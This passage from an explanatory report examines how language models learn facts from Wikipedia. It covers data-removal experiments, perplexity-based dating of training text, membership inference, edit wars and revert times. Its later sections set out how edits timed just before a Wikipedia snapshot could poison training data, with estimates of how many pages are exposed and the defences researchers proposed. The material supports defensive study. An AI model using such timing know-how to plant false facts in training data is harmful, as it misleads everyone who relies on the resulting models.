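How often the subject and the answer appeared in the same passage predicted accuracy better than how often either appeared alone or how many people viewed the Wikipedia page. Page views are therefore a poor substitute for counting passages. Larger models did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but size made little difference for rarer facts, which would include most facts about a small museum. This trend may not hold for commercial models, which have far more than one billion weights.

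The best LMEnt model, trained only on Wikipedia, answered 66% of the questions whose subject and answer often appear together. OLMo-1B, which trained on a broad mixture and many times more text, also scored 66%. Wikipedia alone is evidently enough to teach a small model much of this common knowledge, though OLMo-1B may have learned it elsewhere, since facts so common appear all over the web. Across all questions, LMEnt scored 7.4%, OLMo-1B 10.4% and the newer OLMo-2-1B 13.9%. Gottesman and colleagues attribute the gap with the strongest models mainly to rare facts. The rest of the web seems to contribute most on facts that Wikipedia mentions only a few times.

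How often a fact appears in training data only partly explains whether a model learns it. Between consecutive checkpoints, the largest LMEnt model learned some facts that had appeared fewer than ten times and forgot others that had appeared more than a thousand times. Gottesman and colleagues also found that correct answers were associated with text that named both entities explicitly instead of using phrases such as "the team". These findings are all correlations, and facts that Wikipedia repeats often may also be easier to guess or more closely tied to other facts the model has learned.

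### What happens when researchers remove the evidence

Changing the training text and retraining the model gives causal evidence. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewriting History* with OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training text and checkpoints saved during training. The researchers picked facts that the model learned during a short stretch of early training, altered the documents in that stretch, and retrained from the same starting point.

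Researchers first replaced every training document that named both the subject and the answer, such as France and Paris. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer to each kind of question. When they replaced every document that named either one, the model no longer learned the facts. This required replacing 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with less than 5% in the first test. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in both tests, so the effect did not come from general damage to the model. Moving documents that named both entities to an earlier part of training made the model learn the facts sooner.

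So documents that mention an entity cause a model to learn facts about it, but the documents that appear to state the fact are only part of the cause. The model was also trained on a good deal of text before the altered stretch, and some of the knowledge that remained may have come from that earlier text. Cohen, Carré and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, took a broader approach. They trained pairs of models on the same text but hid the names of entities from one model in each pair. Hiding the names also suppresses the learning of facts, according to Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*.

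Sindlinger and colleagues carried out the removal on Wikipedia itself. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on English Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts whose subject and answer appear together at least ten times in the text. They counted a fact as known only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of the question. The model knew 20.5% of the facts, or about 660.

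For each fact the first model knew, they deleted every sentence that contained both names. They also deleted sentences with only one of the names, unless that name had 30,000 or more mentions, because removing it would have distorted the whole corpus. They then trained a second model on the remaining text, and its accuracy was only 3.2 points lower.

The second model lost 261 facts, about 40% of those the first one knew. Since the overall score fell by just 3.2 points, it must also have gained roughly 160 that the first had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that deletions can help by removing competing wrong answers. For example, with most mentions of Warsaw gone, the model no longer chooses it over Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. The second model also got about 400 of the first model's facts right even though the evidence for them had been deleted. It may have guessed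 some of these from related facts or common answers, and the filter will have missed some mentions that used other names. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, with the text in a different order, so an unknown part of both the losses and the gains is due to chance.

Even if the Tarn Street page contained 1897 when the snapshot was taken, a model trained without the page might still have answered 1897.

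Data attribution methods, which estimate which training documents caused an output, do not yet settle such cases. Sindlinger and colleagues applied one of the leading methods to their Wikipedia model and examined the ten sentences it rated most influential for each fact. Only 19% of these sentences contained both the subject and the answer, while 66% contained just one of them. Sentences with just one may have helped the model learn the fact, given what Nadkarni and colleagues found, but they don't identify the page the model learned it from.

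### Facts found in only one language

Wikipedia exists in hundreds of language editions, and many subjects have an article in only one. ECLeKTic, a benchmark that Goldman, Shaham and colleagues published in 2025, uses these articles to infer which language a model learned a fact in. If a subject has a page only in the Hebrew Wikipedia, for example, a model that answers a question about it in Hebrew probably learned the answer from Hebrew text. The benchmark then tests whether the model can answer the same question in other languages. Even the strongest models tested often could not, and larger models remembered more facts without becoming much better at using them in other languages.

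The marker is imperfect because Hebrew newspapers and websites may cover the same subject, so a correct answer is stronger evidence of the source's language than of Wikipedia as the source. The design also leaves out famous subjects because they have articles in many languages. Because nobody altered the training text, ECLeKTic can't distinguish a failure to transfer a fact between languages from a failure to learn it well.

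Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, ran the corresponding experiment for Persian. They took a small model trained on English, continued its training on Persian web text, and tested it in Persian on 500 facts with closely matched wrong answers. With the full Persian text, the model chose the right answer 46.6% of the time. When they removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the facts' subjects, the score fell to 32.4%. When they instead removed a similar amount of unrelated text, the score was 47.2%, so the loss came from the missing evidence, not the smaller amount of text. Before the Persian training, the model scored 26.0%, which is the realistic minimum.

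About two thirds of the improvement over that floor therefore depended on Persian sentences about the subjects. The rest came mostly from subjects that English text mentions very often. On subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English text, the model scored close to the floor in Persian, even when it answered correctly in English. Oji and colleagues used general web text, a model with 572 million weights, and two languages with different scripts, so results may be better with larger models and more similar languages. For an obscure subject, though, an edit to one language edition of Wikipedia may have little effect on a model's answers in another language.

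### Whether models give reliable sources more credit

Exposure counts give equal weight to a sentence from an encyclopedia and a sentence from a spam page, but some experiments suggest that models can learn to absorb more from text that shows signs of coming from a reliable source.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) gave famous people meaningless code names and trained a model on statements about who each name stood for. One tag marked statements that agreed with questions and answers in the same training text, and another marked statements that did not. They then trained the model on tagged statements about new code names, this time without questions. The model later answered questions about the new names better when their statements had carried the tag that first marked agreement. Frequency cannot explain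 the difference, because both kinds of statement appeared equally often in the second round. This is causal evidence that a model can learn to take more from one kind of text than another.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, tested a source label similar to a web address. They trained models on invented biographies. One eighth of the text repeated biographies of a fixed set of people, and the rest described people who rarely reappeared. When models saw each repeated biography about 100 times, the other text cut the knowledge they stored from the repeated biographies by a factor of about 20. Adding the same label to the start of every repeated biography, as if each began with "wikipedia.org", recovered most of the loss. The training data didn't identify the label as a sign of quality, but the models learned to prioritize storing text that carried it because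 the facts in that text were repeated.

In that experiment, the model gave a source more weight because the source repeated its claims. The biographies were all invented, so accuracy was not a factor, and a website that consistently repeated falsehoods might gain the same weight. Developers also usually remove the signals that such a label would provide. Olmo 3's Wikipedia text, for example, went through a program that removes the site's markup. A model could still recognise an encyclopedia article by its style, but neither experiment tested whether it then gives the article more weight.

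Some evidence also suggests that models don't discriminate strongly between sources. For example, Slocum and colleagues' models absorbed plausible false facts despite warning notices. The SMeL Test, a benchmark by Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), checks whether models ignore untrustworthy documents that appear in the prompt alongside better ones. No model did so consistently, and the best commercial model tested still went wrong up to 70% of the time in some tasks. The newest models may do better. The test covers how models handle text in the prompt, so it is more relevant to retrieval than to what they learn in training.

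Multiplying Wikipedia's exposure by a trust factor would therefore be unsafe. The experiments show that such a factor can exist, but no one has measured it for Wikipedia in an ordinary training mixture.

### Closed models

The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish Wikipedia's share of their training data, how many passes training makes over it, or how much text they generate from it. Open models are an uncertain guide to these numbers. GPT-3's training made five times as many passes over Wikipedia as the main phase of Olmo 3's did, and questions generated from Wikipedia made up more of Olmo 3's training data than the articles did.

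Researchers could measure this directly by training two large models, one on an ordinary web mixture and one on the same mixture without Wikipedia or any text copied or generated from it, and comparing what the models know. The removal experiments described here instead use small models, short stretches of training, or text from Wikipedia alone.

An outside investigator can still make a rough estimate for a particular claim by searching an open collection such as Dolma 3 for documents that contain it and counting what share of them appear to derive from Wikipedia. If nearly all do, Wikipedia is the likely source for a closed model too, whatever its share of that model's training data, because few independent sources contained the claim.

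## Working out which version of a page a model learned

Suppose the evidence suggests that a model learned the Tarn Street Museum's founding year from Wikipedia. The page has been revised many times, and the model may have learned from one version or several. The developer's announced cutoff, the date at which the training text supposedly ends, rules out only versions published after it. A more useful date is the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that best matches the model's knowledge. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to measure it and found that some models match versions of Wikipedia several years older than the newest one in their training text.

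### How the dating method works

A model usually predicts text better if it has trained on that text. Among successive versions of the same pages, the versions with the lowest perplexity should therefore be closest to the ones in the training data. Cheng and colleagues based a six-step procedure on this idea.

1. Choose pages that change a lot. They took 5,000 of the most edited pages on English Wikipedia.
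2. Collect one version of each page for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, which gives 85 versions per page.
3. Measure the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.
4. For each month, discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the readings and average the rest. With 5,000 pages, this removes 125 readings at each end, including oddities such as a page that spent a month as a redirect.
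5. Scale the monthly averages so that they run from 0 to 1.
6. Take the month that scores 0 as the effective cutoff.

If P(*m*) is the trimmed average for month *m*, and P(min) and P(max) are the lowest and highest averages over the whole period, the scaling formula is:

scaled score(*m*) = (P(*m*) − P(min)) ÷ (P(max) − P(min))

Here is an illustration with invented numbers, using five months instead of 85.

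| Month | Average perplexity | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 12.6 | 1.00 |
| January 2019 | 12.1 | 0.38 |
| January 2020 | 11.8 | 0.00 |
| January 2021 | 12.0 | 0.25 |
| January 2022 | 12.4 | 0.75 |

The effective cutoff is January 2020. Scaling lets researchers compare models whose raw perplexities differ, but it hides how shallow a curve is. The highest average here is about 7% above the lowest, and a difference of 0.7% could have produced the same scaled scores. Cheng and colleagues advise reading the result as a range of likely dates, since the low point is often broad.

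A version of a page may also be easy to predict because of how it is written. To check for this, Cheng and colleagues searched the public training text of several models for documents resembling their 5,000 pages. They matched each document to the month whose version could be turned into it with the fewest character changes, and ignored documents that differed from every version by 20% or more. Perplexity was generally lowest around the months with the most matching documents. Models trained on different collections also had their lowest perplexity in different months on the same pages, which the writing alone can't explain.

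### What the method found

GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia, three families of open models trained on the Pile, all matched Wikipedia as of March 2020. The Pile's Wikipedia snapshot dates from that month and appears three times in the dataset.

RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA, best matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019, even though its training text includes a complete Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023. FalconRW's developers left out wikipedia.org because they intended to add a clean copy of Wikipedia separately in other models. FalconRW's perplexity was still lower on Wikipedia text from late 2019 to early 2021, and lowest around January 2020, because the model had learned Wikipedia text from other websites.

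Perplexity was lowest at the same date for larger and smaller models in the same family, and the results held for any sample of more than 50 pages. The method also worked as expected on New York Times articles, which Cheng and colleagues grouped by month of publication. For models whose web text ended in 2020, perplexity rose early that year. The announced cutoff date was a fair guide for these articles, which mostly stay unchanged after publication, but a poor one for pages that people keep revising.

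### Why old versions outweigh new ones

This is partly because new crawls contain old text, including Wikipedia articles that other sites copied years earlier and never updated. Cheng and colleagues found that a Common Crawl release from 2023 can contain versions of Wikipedia pages going back to 2016. In RedPajama's training text, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents they found matched versions from before 2023, even though the dataset includes a complete Wikipedia snapshot from that year.

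Near-duplicates also survive deduplication. FalconRW's training text has two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty in which long passages differ only in their citation numbers, so [147] in one is [148] in the other. C4, a widely used collection built from a single crawl in April 2019, has two copies of the Natalie Portman article that differ only in spacing. RedPajama's web text even contains ten exact copies of the same version of the Adam Sandler article, although its developers had removed repeated paragraphs.

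Stricter deduplication can make a model less current. The version of Pythia trained on a deduplicated Pile matched an older Wikipedia than the standard version did, because deduplication had removed the deliberate extra copies of the March 2020 snapshot. This gave the older copies from the web more influence.

So a page corrected today has to outweigh every old copy still in circulation. Suppose the Tarn Street page has given the date as 1911 for ten years, and an editor changes it to 1897 after somebody finds council minutes proving the earlier date. The next training mixture includes the corrected page, at 0.68 passes, and 12 old copies from other websites, at 0.55 passes each. The document counts are invented, but the numbers of passes are those of Olmo 3. The expected exposure is 0.68 for 1897 and 6.6 for 1911, so the correction makes up 9% of the total. Tripling the weight of the Wikipedia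 snapshot, as the Pile does, would raise that to 24%.

The same imbalance makes a model less likely to learn a brief error introduced into a correct page. If 1911 is correct and the page gave 1897 for only three days, few websites will have copied the error, and older copies will still give 1911.

### Newer models

Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the perplexity test on five newer models and combined the results with the low points that Cheng and colleagues had found for eight older ones. They also ran their verb-tense test on each base model. The table shows nine of the 13 models.

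| Model | End of training text | Best-matching Wikipedia | Year the tense changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | Early 2023 | January 2020 | 2021 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| OLMo 7B | Early 2023 | Early 2020 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |
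| Llama 3.2 1B | December 2023 | November 2020 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |

Across all 13 models, the date of the best-matching Wikipedia version differed from the end of the training text by an average of 2.7 years, while the tense test was off by about ten months. Van Adrichem and colleagues correctly conclude that tense is the better guide to when training text ends, but someone tracing an edit needs the date of the Wikipedia text, which the matching test estimates. The two dates can be years apart. OLMo 2 7B, for example, treats 2023 as past but predicts the September 2018 version of Wikipedia best.

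The individual dates are rough. The two Llama 3.2 models have the same announced cutoff, but the Wikipedia versions they match best are 18 months apart, so a gap of a few months between two models probably means little.

The year a model treats as current seems to follow its latest training text more closely. Between the end of OLMo 2's main phase and the end of its midtraining, the year at which the model switches tense moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often years and tenses occurred together in samples of text from each stage, and the counts moved in the same direction.

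The tense used by the newer Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families was also hard to change with a prompt. Some models always gave the year specified in the prompt, but even the best changed its tense to match for only 53% of the years tested. Directly editing OLMo 2's weights could change its tense, but hardly changed the year it gave when asked.

Researchers have dated the knowledge of more recent commercial models by asking about the news, which requires no token probabilities. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked each model 1,713 questions about unpredictable events from 2021 to 2025, graded the answers from 0 to 2, and looked for dates at which the average score dropped. The score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped at September 2023, although its announced cutoff is in mid-2024. When asked for its cutoff, the model gave September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from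 1.25 to 0.93 at February 2023, then to 0.05 at December 2024, close to its announced cutoff.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that an early, partial drop like Claude's may mark the end of one phase of training. But five models from four developers had their first drop within eight days of each other in February 2023. The four developers are unlikely to have all ended a training phase at that time, so the questions themselves, or web text the developers share, may be part of the cause.

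*HindsightBench* (2026) lists behavioural estimates of the cutoffs for two models of 2026, June 2025 for GPT-5.5 and October 2025 for Claude Sonnet 5. Such estimates can also help when a developer gives no date, as with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for which *Re-Search* (2026) cites an estimate of December 2024. None of these tests identifies which version of Wikipedia a model learned, and OLMo 2's results are a good reason not to infer it from the model's knowledge of the news.

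### When a model has learned both versions

A model can learn a new fact and still answer with the old one. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found that at least 20 knew about the reform. When asked which province an old address is in, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. This rose to as much as 100% when the question included a date after the reform.

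Where the date appeared made a large difference. When Phan and Nguyen turned off step-by-step reasoning and put the current date in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's question), 10 of 12 models still named only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers.

A plausible explanation is that old text about the provinces vastly outnumbers new text, but the study didn't measure any model's training data. The case also differs from a correction because the old answers were once true. The Tarn Street Museum's founding year never changed, so adding a date to the question should do less to shift a model's answer from 1911 to 1897.

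*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found a much weaker tendency to favour old facts. It compared the probabilities that four open models gave to an earlier and a later holder of the same position. Among cases where the model could produce the later name when given a date, the earlier name was more probable in 4% to 10%. These changes happened between 2010 and 2024, so many of the later names had years to accumulate in training text, while Vietnam's new provinces were recent. If that explains the difference, models should favour an old error less as new text accumulates.

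Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo 2 models for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics. On 4% of prompts, the base models gave the answer that was current at the end of their training text, and on 81% they gave a real but older answer. The models may not have learned some of the newer answers. An investigator should therefore check that a model can produce the corrected fact at all before concluding that it learned both versions and defaults to the old one.

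### Dating a single sentence

The perplexity method gives one date for a whole source, so a result of mid-2019 doesn't mean that the model learned the mid-2019 version of every page. The method also needs token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide. It relies on heavily edited pages, because the opening of a rarely edited page may stay the same for years, giving every version the same score. Heavily edited pages tend to cover famous subjects, which other websites copy most. Old copies may therefore have less effect on which version of the Tarn Street page a model learned than the result for Wikipedia as a whole suggests.

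An investigator trying to date one changed sentence can score just the changed words, because a single year hardly affects the perplexity of a page. The procedure below is extrapolated from these studies, none of which tested it on a single sentence.

1. List every version of the sentence in the page's history, with the dates between which each one stood.
2. Give the model the same preceding text each time and calculate D for 1897 against 1911, minus the baseline from invented museums.
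3. Do the same for other small changes to the page. Suppose an editor changed "two galleries" to "three galleries" in February, and another changed "open daily" to "closed on Mondays" in June. A model that favours "three galleries" and "open daily" probably learned a version from between those months. One such pair is weak evidence, but a dozen can narrow the range.
4. Test an earlier model from the same developer, trained on text from before the edit. If it favours 1897 just as strongly, the edit of 30 April isn't needed to explain the preference.
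5. If the training text is public, search it for each version of the sentence. Finding the 1897 version there is far better evidence than any score, though it doesn't prove that this document caused the answer.

Even a range of February to June doesn't establish that a snapshot or crawl caught the page during its three days with 1897.

### What membership inference can add

Membership inference methods, which test whether a particular text was in a model's training data, are unreliable for single documents and especially bad at telling two versions of one page apart. An investigator who tested the 1897 page and the 1911 page therefore couldn't rely on the results to show which one the model had trained on.

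In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the trace a single document leaves in a model. They reran OLMo 2 1B's midtraining, which covers 50 billion tokens, with some of the text replaced. From each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they inserted one, chosen by coin flip. They then compared the resulting model with the one from the Allen Institute's own run, which used the same text in the same order apart from the replacements.

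For documents new to the model, one exposure raised the log-probability by an average of 0.022 per token, making each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But documents vary so much that the gain rarely shows whether a particular one was inserted. The basic test detected only 3.8% of inserted documents at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unseen ones. An outside investigator would usually do worse, because they would have no near-identical model to compare with.

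When Banaei and colleagues tested scientific papers, the gain grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to the 32 they tried. The test began to catch most of the inserted papers at four to eight copies. An old sentence repeated across many websites should therefore be much easier to detect than a correction that appears once. Appearing later in training gave a document little advantage, because the traces of early documents started out stronger and faded to almost the same level as those of late ones. That balance depends on how the developer reduces the size of the training adjustments over time, so it may not hold for other models.

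Groups of documents are much easier to test. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection when they used their near-identical comparison model, and 87 when they used the public checkpoint from before this stage. An investigator could apply this approach to many pages that changed shortly before a particular Wikipedia snapshot to test whether a model trained on that snapshot. A positive result would show that the altered Tarn Street page could have reached the model if it was in that snapshot.

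The comparison pages need to be chosen carefully, because training on some documents also makes similar, unseen documents easier to predict. Scientific papers outside the training data gained 0.042 per token, more than the additional 0.023 from training on a paper itself. A model trained on many pages about local museums may therefore predict the 1897 page well without having trained on it.

Post-training left 89% of the average gain in place, so the finished assistant retains most of the evidence, but extracting it is harder. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 membership tests on OLMo 2, and the best reached an AUC of 0.68. AUC is the chance that a test scores a random trained text above a random untrained one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the trained and untrained texts were no longer matched for features such as date and wording, the AUCs of individual tests changed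 by as much as 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down. Comparing two versions of a Wikipedia page raises the same problem, because they always differ in date and wording.

Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, tried to tell such versions apart. Their method, which works on closed models, gives the model the first half of a text, samples 50 continuations, and measures how much of the real second half they reproduce. On old and new Wikipedia articles about different subjects, the method scored 0.83 for GPT-4o. When they compared the 2016 and 2024 versions of the same article summaries, the score fell to 0.55, and it was no higher than 0.64 for any model they tested.

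Hallinan and colleagues assumed that the 2016 versions were in the training data, which nobody outside OpenAI can check for GPT-4o. Some of these models may also have trained on versions from the years between. Even so, the drop suggests that much of the higher score came from differences in subject and period. An investigator studying a closed model would do better to compare successive models' answers about the disputed year and other dated changes than to compute a membership score for the page.

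## Working out whether a disputed or short-lived edit was collected

The most direct way to find out whether a snapshot includes an edit is to open the snapshot. Wikipedia's snapshot files contain each page's text and details of the revision it came from. An investigator who knows which file a developer used, and can still get a copy, can look up the Tarn Street page and read the year. Common Crawl's public archive allows a similar check for other websites.

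Developers often don't say which file they used. The investigator then has to estimate how likely it is that 1897 was on the page when it was collected, without knowing when that was. This depends mostly on how long 1897 stayed on the page and whether someone timed the edit around a snapshot.

### How editors fight over a page

In an edit war, editors repeatedly undo each other's changes. Reverts alone are a poor sign of one, because editors also revert vandalism. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, separated the two by looking for mutual reverts, where each of two editors has undone the other's work. They used the January 2010 snapshot of English Wikipedia and counted a revert whenever a revision exactly matched an earlier one. Their measure of controversy is:

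M = E × Σ min(N₁, N₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of edits that the two editors in a pair have made to the page, and E is the number of editors who have taken part in mutual reverts. Each pair except the highest-scoring one adds the smaller of its two edit counts to the sum. Vandals rarely make many edits before administrators ban them, so pairs that include a vandal add little. A vandal with three edits and a regular editor with 500 add 3, while two regulars with 400 and 500 edits add 400.

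Yasseri and colleagues compared the scores with human judgements and then treated pages with an M above 1,000 as controversial. About 12,000 of the 3.2 million articles (0.4%) passed that threshold, and fewer than 100 scored above a million.

This measure misses most small disputes. A war between two people scores zero because the formula leaves out the top pair of editors, and the researchers also excluded articles with fewer than 100 edits. The two editors who keep reversing each other over the Tarn Street Museum's founding year would therefore not be counted. The 0.4% is the share of pages with large wars, and a snapshot can capture a contested version of many other pages.

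Most large edit wars follow one of two patterns. On some pages, the fighting builds, peaks and stops at a version that editors then leave alone. On others, including nearly all pages with an M above a million, it never stops. A smaller group of pages alternates between war and peace. In a sample of 44 articles about settled, factual subjects, a new war broke out about every 1,300 edits.

A few editors usually do most of the fighting. On many pages, five pairs of editors accounted for more than half of the controversy score M. When Yasseri and colleagues read the discussion pages, they found that debates rarely ended on the merits. More often an outsider stepped in, one side gave up from exhaustion, or one side had more people. The version that survives an edit war and enters later snapshots is therefore not necessarily the better-supported one.

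Contested subjects vary by language. Football provoked far more conflict on Spanish Wikipedia than elsewhere. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024), which draws on about 4.7 million reverts in 13 language editions, notes unusual conflict over sex and sexuality on the Czech edition. So a lack of conflict on an English page is weak evidence that the same subject is uncontested in another language.

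Yang, Costas and colleagues (2025), in *Contested Citations*, searched 609,256 English articles created since 2018 for scientific papers that editors kept adding and removing. They counted a dispute when at least two editors between them added or removed the same paper three or more times within seven days. They found 2,221 disputes on 1,669 articles, about 0.3% of those searched. In a check of 100 flagged cases, 88 were real disputes.

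The median dispute lasted less than a day in almost every field, and most were over within three days. Some may have moved to the discussion page without being settled. The disputed pages overlapped little with the pages that score highest on M. The article on Jesus, for example, has an M of more than eight million but only five of these disputes. An investigator who relies on a list of famously controversial pages will therefore miss many disputes over sources.

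### A snapshot samples the war

Suppose the Tarn Street editors disagree all summer, and the page shows 1911 for 70% of that time and 1897 for the other 30%. A snapshot taken at a random moment that summer has a 70% chance of containing 1911.

The shares should be calculated from the hours each version stood, which the page's history records, because the number of edits can be misleading. If each side makes ten edits, but the supporters of 1911 restore their year within an hour and their opponents only log in every few evenings, 1911 will still be on the page most of the time.

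More collections make it likelier that the longer-standing version comes out ahead. With five independent crawls, the chance that at least three contain 1911 is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

With 15 crawls it is about 0.95. But the chance that at least one of the five crawls contains the other year, 1897, is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, so a developer who combines the five will probably train on both years.

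These calculations assume that the crawls are independent, but crawls taken close together are not. Yasseri and colleagues found that edits come in bursts, especially on disputed pages, where one edit makes another more likely soon afterwards. Five crawls in the same quiet afternoon will all find the same version, so they count as only one. For crawls spaced over a few days, the chance of a majority for 1911 will usually be between 0.70 and 0.84.

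Most of the disputes that Yang and colleagues found were too short for this kind of sampling to matter much. A monthly snapshot has about a one in 30 chance of falling within a dispute that lasts a day. Otherwise it contains the text from before the dispute or the version that won. An investigator should first check which version won if the dispute was short, and how long each version was live if it was long.

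### How long bad edits last

The same reasoning works for a single bad edit. If nobody timed the edit around the snapshots, the chance that a snapshot includes it is roughly the time it stayed up divided by the time between snapshots. This table assumes a 30-day month and shows the chance that at least one snapshot contains the edit.

| Time the edit stood | One snapshot a month | Two snapshots a month |
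|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.14% | 0.28% |
| 1 day | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| 3 days | 10% | 20% |
| 10 days | 33% | 67% |

The May snapshot included the year 1897, although the year was up for only three days and so had about a one in ten chance of being collected.

How quickly a bad edit disappears depends on who or what notices it. According to staff notes on Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker, bots revert some edits within seconds, and editors who watch the list of recent changes or a personal list of pages catch others within minutes. The rest remain until somebody comes across them by chance.

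A snapshot of English Wikipedia would probably contain more damage than usual if it was taken while ClueBot NG, a bot that reverts suspected vandalism, was down. The bot broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, found that damaging edits took almost twice as long to revert during those breakdowns, although human editors eventually reverted them.

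Another Wikimedia Phabricator task lists only nine Wikipedias with bots of this kind, which may help explain why some languages clean up more slowly. Early data in the same task suggested that people later undo about 10% of the bots' reverts. Some of these people will be vandals restoring their own work, but others must be restoring good edits that a bot removed by mistake. A correction can therefore be missing from a snapshot because a bot mistook it for vandalism.

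Estimates of typical revert times vary widely because they are based on different edits. In the English Wikipedia data of Carlini and colleagues, about half of reverts came within five minutes and 90% within a day. Their method is biased towards short times because it assumes that each revert undid the edit just before it, when the damage may have been older.

Newcomers' edits tend to last longer. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) examined 12,666 newcomer edits that were reverted within 48 hours. Newcomers reverted 1,375 of these themselves, typically after one minute. When another editor reverted the edit, the median time was 105 minutes. The true median for newcomers' edits must be longer, because the study excluded edits that were reverted after more than two days.

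The longest revert times come from a tabulation by a Wikimedia engineer, xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, which covers about 467 million reverted revisions on all the foundation's wikis since they began. Only 55% were reverted within 48 hours and 62% within a week, while 13% lasted more than a year. In 35% of cases the revert came in a later calendar month than the edit, so a snapshot taken at the turn of the month could have captured the edit.

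Those figures would badly overstate the problem on Wikipedia. They include Wiktionary, a family of dictionaries, and on some of its smaller editions more than 99% of reverts came in a later month. They also count every revision between two identical versions of a page as reverted, including any good ones. The table still shows that revert times have a very long tail, which a median doesn't reflect.

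An investigator studying a particular edit should find out from the page history how long it stayed up, and use these general figures only to plan how many pages to check.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Dividing the time an edit stood by the gap between snapshots estimates the chance that it was collected, but only if nobody timed the edit to be caught. An edit made shortly before its page is copied needs to survive only briefly, and in 2022 pages were copied in a regular enough order for someone to time edits this way.

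A timed edit can still fail if it is made after the page has been copied, or so early that an editor reverts it before the copy is made. Carlini and colleagues combined the uncertainty about copying times with their data on reverts and estimated that 6.5% of English Wikipedia's pages could have been copied into a snapshot with a bad edit in place.

This figure is much lower than the 32% of reverts that took over an hour, partly because some edits would have come too late. The researchers also assumed the least favourable copying time wherever they were unsure of it.

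The 6.5% is an estimate of what was possible. Carlini and colleagues worked only from Wikipedia's public records and made no edits. They note that limits on editing speed, and bans on the accounts and addresses involved, would keep anyone from reaching 6.5% in practice. The figure doesn't measure the share of Wikipedia pages that are wrong in a snapshot, and it isn't evidence that anyone has tried such an attack.

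They repeated the estimate for 35 other language editions and got figures from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The figure was higher than for English in 22 of them. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes it easier to predict when each page will be copied. The same limits and bans apply to these editions, so the real risk is again lower than the estimates.

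An edition with a low figure may still be vulnerable. For editions with very few edits, such as Slovak and Slovenian, the researchers could establish copying times only loosely, so their cautious method gave a very low estimate.

The timing of a single edit is at best weak evidence of manipulation. Tarn Street's editor changed the year a few hours before a snapshot, but with two snapshots a month, many innocent edits will fall just as close to one. If a group of accounts repeatedly edited just before pages were copied, that would be much harder to explain as chance.

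### Random order and a holding period

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences for Wikipedia. The first is to copy the pages in random order over a full day. Nobody could then tell when a given page's turn would come, and a bad edit would have to last most of the day to be sure of inclusion. They put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours, so the share of articles protected would be:

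1 − 2.5 ÷ 24 ≈ 89.5%

This assumes that a reverted edit stays reverted. If someone uses fresh accounts to put it back, the protection is weaker.

The second defence is to hold each snapshot before releasing it. During that time, Wikimedia would apply any reverts and fixes that editors make to the copied pages, but only those from trusted editors, because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to remove good text. Holding a snapshot for a day rather than five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

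Both percentages cover only bad edits that someone eventually reverts, so the share of all bad edits caught would be lower. Detection is also slower on quiet pages, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. Neither defence would have helped at Tarn Street. The edit stood throughout 1 May, so collecting pages in a random order would have picked up 1897 at any hour that day. A one-day hold would have ended on 2 May, a day before the historian restored 1911.

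A longer hold would catch more of these errors but make the snapshot older. A developer who downloads a snapshot can get much the same benefit without waiting for Wikimedia, by comparing it with a later one and checking text that appears only in the first. The comparison shows where the snapshots differ but not which version is right, because the later one may have lost a good correction.

### What Wikimedia has changed

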